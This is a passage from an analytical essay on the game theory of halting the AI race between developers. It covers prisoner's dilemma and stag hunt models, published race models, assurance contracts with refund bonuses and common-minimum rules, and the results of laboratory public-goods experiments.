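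A developer that stops bears all of the lost earnings but receives only part of the safety benefit. Suppose two developers are racing, with a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would do 600 units of harm to each. If one drops out, the chance falls to 10%, which is worth 30 units to each. But dropping out would cost that developer 50 units in lost earnings, so it stays in the race. Had it dropped out, its rival would have gained 30 units of safety without giving up any earnings, plus whatever business it took over. Together they would have gained 60 units of safety, and billions of other people would have been safer too.

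### A game with two developers

Game theory can show when the incentive to keep going prevents a joint halt. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to race or stop, without knowing the other's choice.

| Choices | What each earns | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 60 each | 0% |
| One races, one stops | 100 for the one that races, 0 for the other | 10% |
| Both race | 50 each | 15% |

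If a catastrophe happens, each developer loses an amount D, whichever of them caused it. The numbers are invented, and only the order of the payoffs matters. Each developer's payoff is slightly higher when both stop than when both race, because they avoid the cost of racing and can keep selling their existing models.

A developer's expected payoff is its earnings minus D times the chance of catastrophe. If D is 200, for example, racing alone is worth 100 minus 10% of 200, which is 80.

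| D | Both stop | It races alone | Both race | It stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 80 | 20 | −20 |
| 600 | 60 | 40 | −40 | −60 |
| 1,200 | 60 | −20 | −130 | −120 |

When D is 200, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one developer stops, the other gets 80 by racing and 60 by stopping. If one developer races, the other gets 20 by racing and loses 20 by stopping. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 20 each, although each would get 60 if both stopped.

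**When D is 600**, the game is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. If the other developer stops, a developer gains 60 by stopping and 40 by racing. If the other races, it loses 60 by stopping and 40 by racing. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Both stopping and both racing are *equilibria*, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Both prefer to stop together, but they can still end up racing.

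**When D is 1,200**, each side does best to stop even if its rival races, a situation game theorists call *harmony*. Against a rival that races, stopping loses 120 and racing loses 130, because the second racer's extra five percentage points of risk add 60 units to its expected loss, more than the 50 it would earn.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when D passes 400, and to harmony at 1,000. Raising the probability of catastrophe has the same effect as raising D. If D stays at 200 but every probability of catastrophe triples, the payoffs are the same as when D is 600.

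### What a conditional promise needs

Suppose each of two developers promises to stop if the other stops. When D is 200, a developer that sees its rival stop can keep its promise and get 60 or break it and get 80, so the promise needs enforcement, such as a penalty of more than 20 for breaking it.

When D is 600, breaking the promise would reduce the developer's payoff from 60 to 40, so it has no reason to cheat a rival that has stopped. But it may not know whether the rival will stop. Stopping gains it 20 if the rival also stops and loses it 20 if the rival races, so it should stop if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. It needs less confidence in the rival when the danger is greater, from about 85% when D is 450 to 20% when D is 800.

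Fear of falling behind can also make a developer less willing to stop. Suppose stopping alone costs a further 60 units because the winner would dominate the loser. At a D of 600, the game is still a stag hunt because this cost never arises if both stop. But a developer now has to be 80% sure its rival will stop, instead of 50%. Verification helps in a stag hunt mainly by giving developers this confidence.

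When D is 1,200, each developer would do better to stop at once, whatever its rival did, so a conditional promise is unnecessary. It may also do harm, because if both developers insist on waiting for the other, both go on losing 130.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield studied these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They call the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem", in a passage that Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. They name five factors that make cooperation likelier:

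- more confidence that others will cooperate
- a higher value of cooperating together
- a smaller loss from cooperating when others don't
- a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation
- a lower value of everyone defecting.

When D is 200, more confidence that a rival will stop isn't enough to justify stopping, because racing is better even if the rival is certain to stop. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the payoff from stopping together is more than 80, or if the payoff from racing alone falls from 100 to less than 80. A rule that kept anyone who broke a joint halt from selling the resulting model could lower the payoff from racing alone in this way. A smaller loss from stopping alone, or a worse outcome when everyone races, reduces the trust needed in a stag hunt but doesn't remove the incentive to race against a rival that has stopped.

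### When the two sides are in different games

Suppose now that the developers disagree about the danger, with A putting the loss at 600 and B at 200. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because stopping alone would be worse. A would have kept a joint halt without enforcement, but B's lower estimate leads both to race. Arguments about the danger that persuade only A won't change this.

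If A estimates the loss at 1,200 and B estimates it at 200, A stops and B races. B gets the outcome it likes best, while A, by its own estimate, loses 120. This is a clear case of free-riding, though B may not even think A has done it a favour.

Developers can disagree about the size of the loss and still both halt. If A puts the loss at 1,200 and B at 600, A will stop whatever B does. Once B knows this, it stops too, because it prefers 60 to 40. The more worried developer's unconditional halt then brings in the less worried one. Whether a lone halt attracts followers or free-riders therefore depends partly on how dangerous the other developers already think AI is.

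Two developers can also agree on the size of the loss without realising it. If each puts the loss at 600 but thinks the other puts it at 200, each expects the other to race, so both race. Evidence of danger can correct this mistake only if the developer that holds it publishes it.

The side that is ahead and the side that is behind can also face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing makes a state safer but slower, so a state with a large enough lead may pause and still win. The results depend on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and the harm of losing control compared with the value of a safe win.

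They find four kinds of outcome. Both states pause if the harm from racing is great enough, and both race if it is small, especially when they are nearly level. Between these is a stag hunt, which they call "Trust". In the fourth, "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when moderate uncertainty keeps both states from being confident that a sprint would succeed.

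Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous, citing open letters and opinion polls. These are only indirect evidence, because the paper's model depends on how the two governments see the cost. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

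### Models in which developers choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

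Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has added to the risk without gaining anything. These effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

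The surprising result concerns information. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*. A leader can be careful if it knows its rival is far behind, but it cuts safety to stay ahead if it knows its rival is close. The outcome is always at least as safe when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing their rivals' capabilities too makes the outcome less safe when enmity is high, but it can make it safer when enmity is low and capability matters little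 compared with risk-taking.

This result is a reason for caution about publishing how close each developer is to the frontier. It doesn't show that developers are safer if they can't tell whether a rival has stopped, because teams in the model can't stop (even the safest team builds its AI) or respond to what another team does. An outside assessor could in principle confirm that a developer is observing a halt without revealing how capable its best model is.

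Competition can also keep developers racing even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Likewise, when D is 600 in the worked game, both developers race and each gets −40.

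*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner takes nearly everything and the catastrophe would strike everyone, the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. To see how this can happen, suppose the chance of catastrophe in the worked game is 10% whether one developer races or both do. Against a rival that races, a developer faces the same expected loss whatever it chooses, so it may as well race and earn 50, even if D, the loss from a catastrophe, is a million. But D still matters if the rival can be persuaded to stop, because a joint halt removes the risk altogether. The result therefore supports the view that a lone halt is pointless when someone else will certainly build the dangerous system, but it has much less bearing on a joint halt.

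### Models in which rivals can respond

Real developers make their choices repeatedly and can react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that can at any moment choose a new speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

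A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, the profits of each therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that races while its rival's path stays the same adds (1 − *g*)α to its own growth. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two figures with the *effective hazard*, a measure of how much disaster risk racing brings:

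- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The three ranges of hazard they create resemble the three values of D, except that below the lower cutoff both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so the game there isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

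The prisoner's dilemma has largely disappeared because each firm sees the other's actions immediately. If one speeds up, the other can race too, so the defector gains little before it loses the benefits of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard stays low enough for the threat of racing to be credible, the firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to permanent racing. No court or regulator has to enforce the arrangement.

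Secrecy weakens this mechanism. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for a fixed period before it deploys a model. If it races in secret while its rival paces, it gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times that period. With *g* at one half, six months of secrecy give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of hazard, pacing fails once the period of secrecy exceeds a critical length, but above the upper cutoff, pacing continues however long the period is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress earlier.

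Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models a halt more closely. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and neither can start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, neither goes beyond a certain limit. A firm that stops at this limit knows that its rival will see it and stop too. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, the rival may continue for a long time before finding out. Stopping first is then such a disadvantage that both firms may race until disaster strikes.

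Faster detection can also make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms trust each other moderately, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, before still better monitoring restores it. Commitments of the form "we stop if they stop" have the same waiting problem.

Both models assume that firms know how risk rises with capability, but disagreement among developers about this can mean that they are playing different games. The models also assume that a rival has time to respond. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently. If he is right, a threat to resume racing comes too late to deter anyone, and the game again resembles one in which each side chooses once.

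### Is AI development a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma further requires that a developer would still rather race even if all its rivals had stopped.

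*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models behave in strategic conflicts, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A joint halt to a dangerous capability race could fit either category. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. That objection matters more in a stag hunt, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

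*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a test for telling a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the loss if the winner loses control, and *p* the chance of that. If nobody builds the AI, both sides get 0. Racing against a rival that has stopped is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is less than 0 if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%; if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The post responds to Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That threshold would be right only if doom were no worse than victory is good.

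The test is sound, but the ratio is hard to estimate. A commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death may value winning almost as much as he fears doom. His threshold could then be close to 50%. Someone who thinks a joint halt would waste most of AI's benefits might even prefer that both sides keep racing. Game theorists call this a *deadlock*, and a conditional promise can't help because the two sides don't both want a joint halt.

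*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how a deadlock can turn into a dilemma. In each round of its game, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely, but unsafe development adds to a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, if both always play safe, the result is worth 59 to each player. If both always play unsafe, it is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk exceeds about 13%, both would have done better to play safe throughout, even though unsafe development is still more tempting in every round. A developer that judges each model release separately could miss this.

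The LessWrong post also assumes that only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds no danger and a developer never gains by stopping alone. In the worked game, a second racer raises the risk from 10% to 15%, which makes harmony possible. As with dropping out of the race, a second racer's effect on the risk depends on whether the first superintelligent system would prevent later ones from doing harm.

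Developers' stated preferences don't settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Amodei agreed with Hassabis's answer at Davos about a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh report that he said he "would prefer that", but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, and would have a particular reason to ask for enforcement. Someone in a stag hunt might ask for it too, to be sure the others would slow down. Amodei has since called a full pause undesirable, so he may see pacing as a stag hunt and an outright halt as closer to a deadlock.

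The fact that developers have kept going doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would also race in a stag hunt if they expected their rivals to. To tell the two apart, we would need to see what a developer did once it had good evidence that every serious rival had stopped. No frontier developer has yet been in that position. Until one is, calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is a guess about what developers want. A wrong guess could do harm, because developers in a stag hunt who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma will expect one another to race, and so will race themselves.

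## Assurance contracts: stopping only if enough others stop

Developers in a stag hunt may keep racing because each fears being the only one to stop. An *assurance contract* removes that fear because its pledges bind only once enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, taking a backer's money only if the campaign reaches its target.

A contract for an AI halt would go through four steps:

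1. An organiser publishes the terms: which work must stop and for how long, whose signatures count, the deadline, and the *participation threshold*, meaning the number, share or named list of parties whose pledges bring the halt into force.
2. Each developer decides whether to pledge.
3. The organiser, or a trustee whom the developers accept, counts the pledges.
4. If the pledges reach the threshold by the deadline, every signer must halt. Otherwise the pledges lapse and everyone carries on as before.

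In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok uses the example of a town that needs a dike against a flood to show what the threshold does. He gives the payoffs to one resident under three rules that the mayor might announce.

| Mayor's rule | Resident helps, others help | Resident stays home, others help | Resident helps, others stay home |
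|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 900 | 950 | −100 |
| Work starts only if enough people volunteer | 900 | 950 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone volunteers | 900 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody helps, the resident gets 0 under every rule. Without a rule, she has two reasons to stay at home: she might waste her effort on a dike that is too low, or she might get the dike without working. The mayor's promise to start only with enough volunteers removes the risk of wasted effort, but she is still better off by 50 if she lets the others do the work. Requiring everyone to take part removes that temptation too, because the dike then won't be built without her.

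A threshold can therefore be enough for developers in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, requiring every developer to sign keeps any of them from free-riding by refusing, but it doesn't keep them from signing and then cheating, so the contract also needs enforcement.

### Five developers under unanimity

Suppose five developers each get 60 if all halt and 20 if all race, as in the worked game above when a catastrophe would reduce each developer's payoff by 200. The contract is enforceable and takes effect only if all five sign. The table shows one developer's payoff. Its last column adds a bonus, explained below, that the organiser pays signers if the contract does not take effect.

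| What the other four do | It refuses | It signs | It signs, with a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sign | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| At least one refuses | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Without the bonus, signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better by 40 when the others have all signed. Game theorists call such a choice *weakly dominant*. The developer doesn't need to trust its rivals to sign, because it loses nothing if they refuse. The argument requires that every developer prefer a joint halt to a joint race. A developer that would rather keep racing can block the contract by itself.

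Even when all five want the halt, they may not get it. If three or fewer have signed, one more signature would still leave the contract short of its threshold, so no developer gains by adding one. Every such pattern, including the one in which nobody signs, is therefore an equilibrium. Of the 32 possible patterns of signing and refusing, 26 are equilibria in which the halt never begins, and only one is an equilibrium in which it does.

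This would matter little if signing had no downside, because a cautious developer would sign just in case. But a company that publicly pledges to halt may alarm investors, and it admits that it considers its own work dangerous. Tabarrok points out that if signing has even a small downside, the only remaining equilibria are that everyone signs or no one does. If developers expect the contract to fail, they will not sign, which makes it fail.

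Suppose a developer loses 10 by signing, whether or not the contract succeeds, and gains 40 if it succeeds. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance that all four rivals sign is above 25%. If each rival independently has a 70% chance of signing, the chance that all four sign is 24%. The developer therefore refuses, although it wants the halt and thinks each rival will probably sign.

### Ways to get the first signatures

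Tabarrok's remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*, pays signatories if the contract fails. The organiser sets a bonus *F*, a price *S* and a threshold *K*. If fewer than *K* people sign, each signatory receives *F*. If at least *K* sign, each signatory pays *S*, and the organiser supplies a public good worth *V* to everyone.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes someone who can pledge $80 towards a public good worth $100 to him. If the contract succeeds and his pledge was necessary, he gains $20. If it fails, he gets a bonus, so he does better by pledging in either case.

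The payoff condition is that *V* is greater than *S* and *F* is greater than zero. If the contract also requires everyone to accept before it takes effect, accepting is better than refusing whatever the others do, so "nobody accepts" is no longer an equilibrium. In the five-developer example, a bonus of 5 has this effect when signing is free. If signing costs 10, the bonus must exceed 10. The organiser pays nothing if all five sign and owes at most four bonuses if any refuse.

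Tabarrok finds that when the threshold *K* is below full participation, exactly *K* people accept and the rest free-ride. The public good still gets built, but each person would rather be among those who don't pay for it. The right threshold for a halt depends partly on what the developers who don't join could do.

Tabarrok's guarantee of success also assumes that the organiser knows how much each person values the good. When he drops this assumption and draws the values uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the organiser's most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that it is usually hard to find many people who all value a good above some minimum. An AI halt needs few signatures, which avoids this problem but makes uncertainty about each developer matter more. If a single essential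 developer secretly prefers to race, an affordable bonus won't change its mind, and the organiser has to pay the others their bonuses.

**Pledging in sequence.** The organiser can also avoid the bad equilibrium by asking developers to sign publicly one after another. After seeing four signatures, the fifth developer signs because it prefers 60 to 20. The fourth expects this and signs too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier developer. This requires no bonus, but each developer has to be confident about what all the later ones want. The last to sign also gains bargaining power, because it can hold out for easier terms once the other four have committed.

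Organisers can at least approach developers in a sensible order. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) recall in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* that Benjamin Franklin advised fundraisers to start with people who would certainly give, then show the list of donors to the undecided. For a halt, this would mean starting with the developer that has already expressed the most concern, unless its rivals would see its signature as a commercial ploy.

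**Pledging in secret.** A trustee could collect signatures privately and publish them only if the contract succeeds. A developer would then risk little embarrassment by signing a contract that fails, which could reduce the loss from signing in the example from 10 to nearly nothing. But a secret signature can't encourage rivals to sign. Publishing a running total without names would preserve some of both advantages, although rivals might easily guess who had signed, since there are only five possible signers.

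**Matching the least ambitious.** So far each developer could only accept or refuse a halt of fixed length. Under a rule of the form "I will do as much as the least of you", each developer instead proposes a length, and all must halt for the shortest length proposed. If the five propose twelve, nine, six, six and three months, all of them halt for three.

A developer that would like everyone to stop for nine months has no reason to propose any other length. If another developer proposes less, the first developer's figure has no effect. If its figure is the lowest, lowering it would shorten everyone's halt, and raising it could commit the developer to a longer halt than it wants. The rule therefore protects developers that propose long halts from exploitation, but it also lets the least willing participant set the length for everyone, or cancel the halt by proposing zero months.

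### Promises that refer to each other

A promise to match others can be empty if it is worded carelessly. If each developer promises to halt for as long as the others actually halt, they can all keep their promises by halting for six months or by not halting at all. The rule about the shortest proposal avoids this problem because it uses numbers that developers submit before anyone stops.

This difficulty applies to conditional commitments in general. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who each promise to match the other's action can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies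 both promises.

Their solution is for each player's commitment to depend on the other's commitment, not on the action that results from it. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple who choose lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The couple's choice of lawyers fully determines the result. Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, so both can do so and reach a cooperative settlement in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

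The equivalent for AI is the pledge "we will halt if our rival has signed this same pledge". It avoids the deadlock described in the first section, in which each developer waits for the other to stop.

Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004) is a formal version of the same idea. Two players submit computer programs, each of which can read the other before choosing an action. The simplest cooperative program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting something else, since the other's program would then defect. But if two players who both want to cooperate write their programs slightly differently, both programs will defect. An assurance contract avoids this because everyone signs the same document.

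Kalai and colleagues prove that with a rich enough set of voluntary commitments, two players can reach any feasible average result that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This also holds for more players if those punishing a defector can coordinate. They call this a *folk theorem*, after similar results about repeated games. Conditional promises can therefore support a halt in principle, even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the theorem doesn't imply that a halt will happen, because it also allows mutual racing and many unequal deals.

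Kalai and colleagues compare the problem of choosing among these outcomes to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. If some developers sign a pledge to halt training for six months and others sign one for twelve, neither pledge may reach its threshold, even if everyone would have accepted either. Talking beforehand usually solves this. Xiong (2018) argues in *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, that a suitably designed protocol can always produce an efficient outcome, meaning one where no party can be made better off without making another worse off. However, someone would still have to design the protocol and persuade all the developers to use it.

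Developers could make sharing information conditional in the same way. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies players who reveal what they privately know only if the others commit to certain actions and disclosures, and finds that they can reach every efficient outcome. This might help two developers that have each found alarming results and don't know that the other has too, because neither would have to publish first.

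All of this theory assumes that commitments are visible and will be kept. Kalai and colleagues say their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. Managers who read a rival company's pledge may not know whether the rival will honour it, whereas a program can't break its own code.

### Deposit, refund and bonus in an AI halt

Crowdfunding pledges are money, so they are easy to refund. In an AI halt, developers mainly pledge not to do something. If the contract fails, they have lost nothing, provided they kept working at full speed until the deadline. A developer that slowed down in anticipation can't get the time back. So that signing alone doesn't cause this loss, the terms should state plainly that it creates no duty to slow down early.

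A *deposit* would instead punish cheating. Each developer could place money with a trustee, get it back if the contract failed or the developer completed the halt, and lose it if the developer broke the terms. In the worked game, the deposit would have to exceed the 20 that a cheater gains. The real figure could be enormous if a cheater might gain control of the whole market. Above some amount, no company could afford the deposit, and computing equipment under outside control might be better security than cash.

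The bonus is the hardest part to fund. In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2019) suggest using an outside donor or an extra fee on successful campaigns. They calculate from their experiment that a crowdfunding site could pay a 10% bonus on failed campaigns by adding 6.2 percentage points to its usual 5% fee. A successful halt produces no such revenue, so governments or philanthropists would have to pay, and they might be reluctant to give money to AI companies after a halt has failed.

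Part of the bonus could be reputational. If the contract failed, the trustee could publish the signatories' names, and a developer that could prove it had been willing to stop might attract staff from one that had refused. This costs the organiser nothing, but it prevents developers from pledging in secret, and a developer might sign only contracts it expects to fail, for the publicity. Doing so is risky if the pledge is enforceable, because enough others may sign that the developer has to stop.

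An organiser who promises refunds and bonuses should put the money in escrow, under a third party's control. Without escrow, a developer would avoid relying on its rivals' goodwill only by relying on the organiser's. An American Economic Association summary of research on money-back guarantees reports that sellers in a laboratory market honoured only 17% of refund requests when refunds were optional.

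### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested these mechanisms by letting small groups, usually students playing for modest sums, invest in a shared project. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token invested returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so investing benefited the group but left the investor 0.6 tokens worse off. The students filled in a table showing how much they would invest for each possible average investment by the others.

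In the 2001 study, about half of the participants were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Cason and colleagues cite figures that put the share of conditional cooperators at 62% across that study and 17 replications. Many people therefore want to cooperate if they can be sure that others will too, which an assurance contract lets them do. But the conditional cooperators in the 2001 study typically gave slightly less than the others' average, so cooperation could still break down over time.

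In *The assurance problem in a laboratory market* (1989), Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker let groups invest in a project that paid out only if total contributions reached a set level. A money-back guarantee raised contributions, but some groups still missed the target. Participants no longer had to fear losing their money, but they could still try to leave a larger share of the cost to others, which the experimenters called "cheap riding".

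#### Adding a bonus

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas put 280 students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each member and 600 on average to the group. They compared an ordinary refund with refunds that included a 20% bonus, either on every pledge or only on pledges made in the first minute.

| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average raised after one minute |
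|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 164 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 165 |
| 20% on first-minute pledges | 67.0% | 50 | 234 |

Without a bonus, groups that started slowly usually failed, and by a wide margin. With a bonus on every pledge, many participants waited and then rushed to contribute in the last seconds, which caused some groups to miss narrowly. A bonus only for early pledges led people to pledge sooner, and they kept contributing after it expired. The difference in success between the two bonuses was not statistically significant, but the early one cost less. An organiser of a halt might likewise limit any benefit to those who sign well before the final deadline.

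The 2019 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas suggests that a bonus is not always necessary. When 120 students, again in groups of ten, had two projects to choose from, a 20% bonus raised the success rate from 30% to almost 60%. When there was only one project, groups without a bonus already succeeded about 58% of the time, and a bonus made no significant difference. For an AI halt, a bonus may therefore add little if everyone is discussing the same text, but help more if competing pledges make it harder to coordinate.

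Bonuses can also be too large. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) say that the theory guarantees success only if the total bonus does not exceed the project's net value. Above that limit, contributors as a group could gain more if the project failed. Very high bonuses did reduce the success rate in that earlier experiment, which offered bonuses of 25%, 50% and 75%.

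#### A common minimum

In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the rule that the lowest proposal binds everyone. Their 500 participants played in groups of four, and in most versions the group members differed in their resources and in how much they benefited from the shared project. They chose whether to join a negotiation, made proposals for three minutes, and then invested. The table shows the average investment as a percentage of the amount that was best for the group.

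| What the group negotiated | Agreements binding | Agreements not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's own commitment | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored share for each, which all had to approve | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all, set by the lowest proposal | 83% | 52% |

Tailored deals worked fairly well when groups agreed on one, but only 43% of negotiations produced an agreement. Each member wanted the others to do more, and no division was an obvious choice. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all members identical resources and benefits, equal shares became the obvious choice and the advantage of the common minimum disappeared.

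Developers also differ in their lead, revenue and computing power, so negotiations over individual terms for a halt could stall in the same way. "Nobody trains for six months" is easier to agree on than five separate limits on computing power, though a uniform halt can burden a company about to start a training run more than one that has just finished. The experiment's participants accepted similar inequality, and 82% of them joined the negotiations for a common minimum even though staying out left them free to profit from the others' investments.

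The last column of the table matters because an early AI agreement might have no enforcement. Unenforced promises still affected behaviour. Groups with a common minimum invested more without enforcement than groups with individual commitments did with it, but they had promised 78% of the best amount and invested only 52%. In a public-good game, two-thirds of the promised investment still achieves something, but if one of five developers secretly continues during a halt, that developer may reach the dangerous capability almost as soon as it would have anyway.

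#### An uncertain danger line

In all these games, participants know how much is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when they don't. Groups of ten could avoid a catastrophe by together contributing enough, and they could announce targets and make non-binding pledges first. Most groups raised the required amount when they knew what it was, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range, contributions collapsed and the groups almost always suffered the catastrophe.

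When a group is close to a known danger line, each member can see that her contribution may save the group, so she has a strong reason to contribute. That reason is weaker if the line is uncertain, because her last euro probably makes no difference. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered only when the range of possible danger lines was quite narrow.

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic, or how long a halt would have to last to prevent that. This uncertainty is a serious problem for informal restraint, in which each developer decides how much caution is enough. An assurance contract can partly solve the problem by setting an artificial threshold that everyone can see, such as five signatures. The fifth signer then knows that its signature decides whether there is a halt, however uncertain the danger is. Developers still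 face that uncertainty when they decide whether the proposed halt is worth having.

### How far the results carry over

Participants in the bonus and common-minimum experiments earned about $24 to $26 on average, for sessions that usually lasted about 90 minutes or less. AI developers would risk billions of dollars, and possibly everyone's life. The logic of a refund or a threshold still holds at high stakes, but cheating is more tempting and much more effort to find loopholes is justified. High stakes could also make developers take the danger more seriously than students take the loss of a few euros.

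The comparisons between mechanisms probably transfer outside the laboratory better than the success rates do. It is plausible that an early incentive brings pledges forward and that a simple common rule is easier to agree on than a complicated one, whoever is negotiating. But there is no reason to think a well-designed halt would succeed 67% or 83% of the time. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that changing the style of negotiation won't automatically produce more cooperation outside the laboratory, and that the number of parties may matter.

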